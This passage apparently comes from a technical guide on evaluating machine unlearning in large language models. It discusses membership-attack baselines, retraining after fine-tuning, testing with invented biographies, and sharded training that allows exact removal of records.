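A weaker attack that scores 51% on the unlearned model may do so because it would also have scored 51% on the original. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which membership attacks on large language models barely beat random guessing. The evaluator should run the attack on the original model first, because if it can't detect the forget set there, its failure after unlearning isn't evidence that the data was removed.

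If the data entered the model during fine-tuning, retraining may be practical. The developer can go back to the model before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage without the forget set, as Hayes and colleagues did many times with PaLM 2. This doesn't work for pretraining data, though a developer can still compare unlearning with retraining on a much smaller model. That would test the unlearning method, but the result might not hold for the large model.

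Before training a model, a developer can add invented records to the training data. For example, they might write 200 fictional biographies and include a random 100. When a real deletion request arrives, they have a copy of the model unlearn the 100 included biographies by the method they will use for the request, then test whether an attack can distinguish these from the 100 left out. Random assignment rules out systematic differences in date, style or source, so no blind baseline is necessary. With only 200 records, however, an accuracy of up to about 56% could easily be due to chance. The test is also weak evidence about real records that are more distinctive than the biographies or that appear many times in the training data.

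Some developers may be able to set up training so that later retraining takes less compute. Hayes and colleagues describe a method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which gives exact unlearning. But each part has to be large enough to train a good model, and running several large models for every answer takes a lot of compute. If the records to be removed are spread across all the parts, the developer still has to retrain every model.
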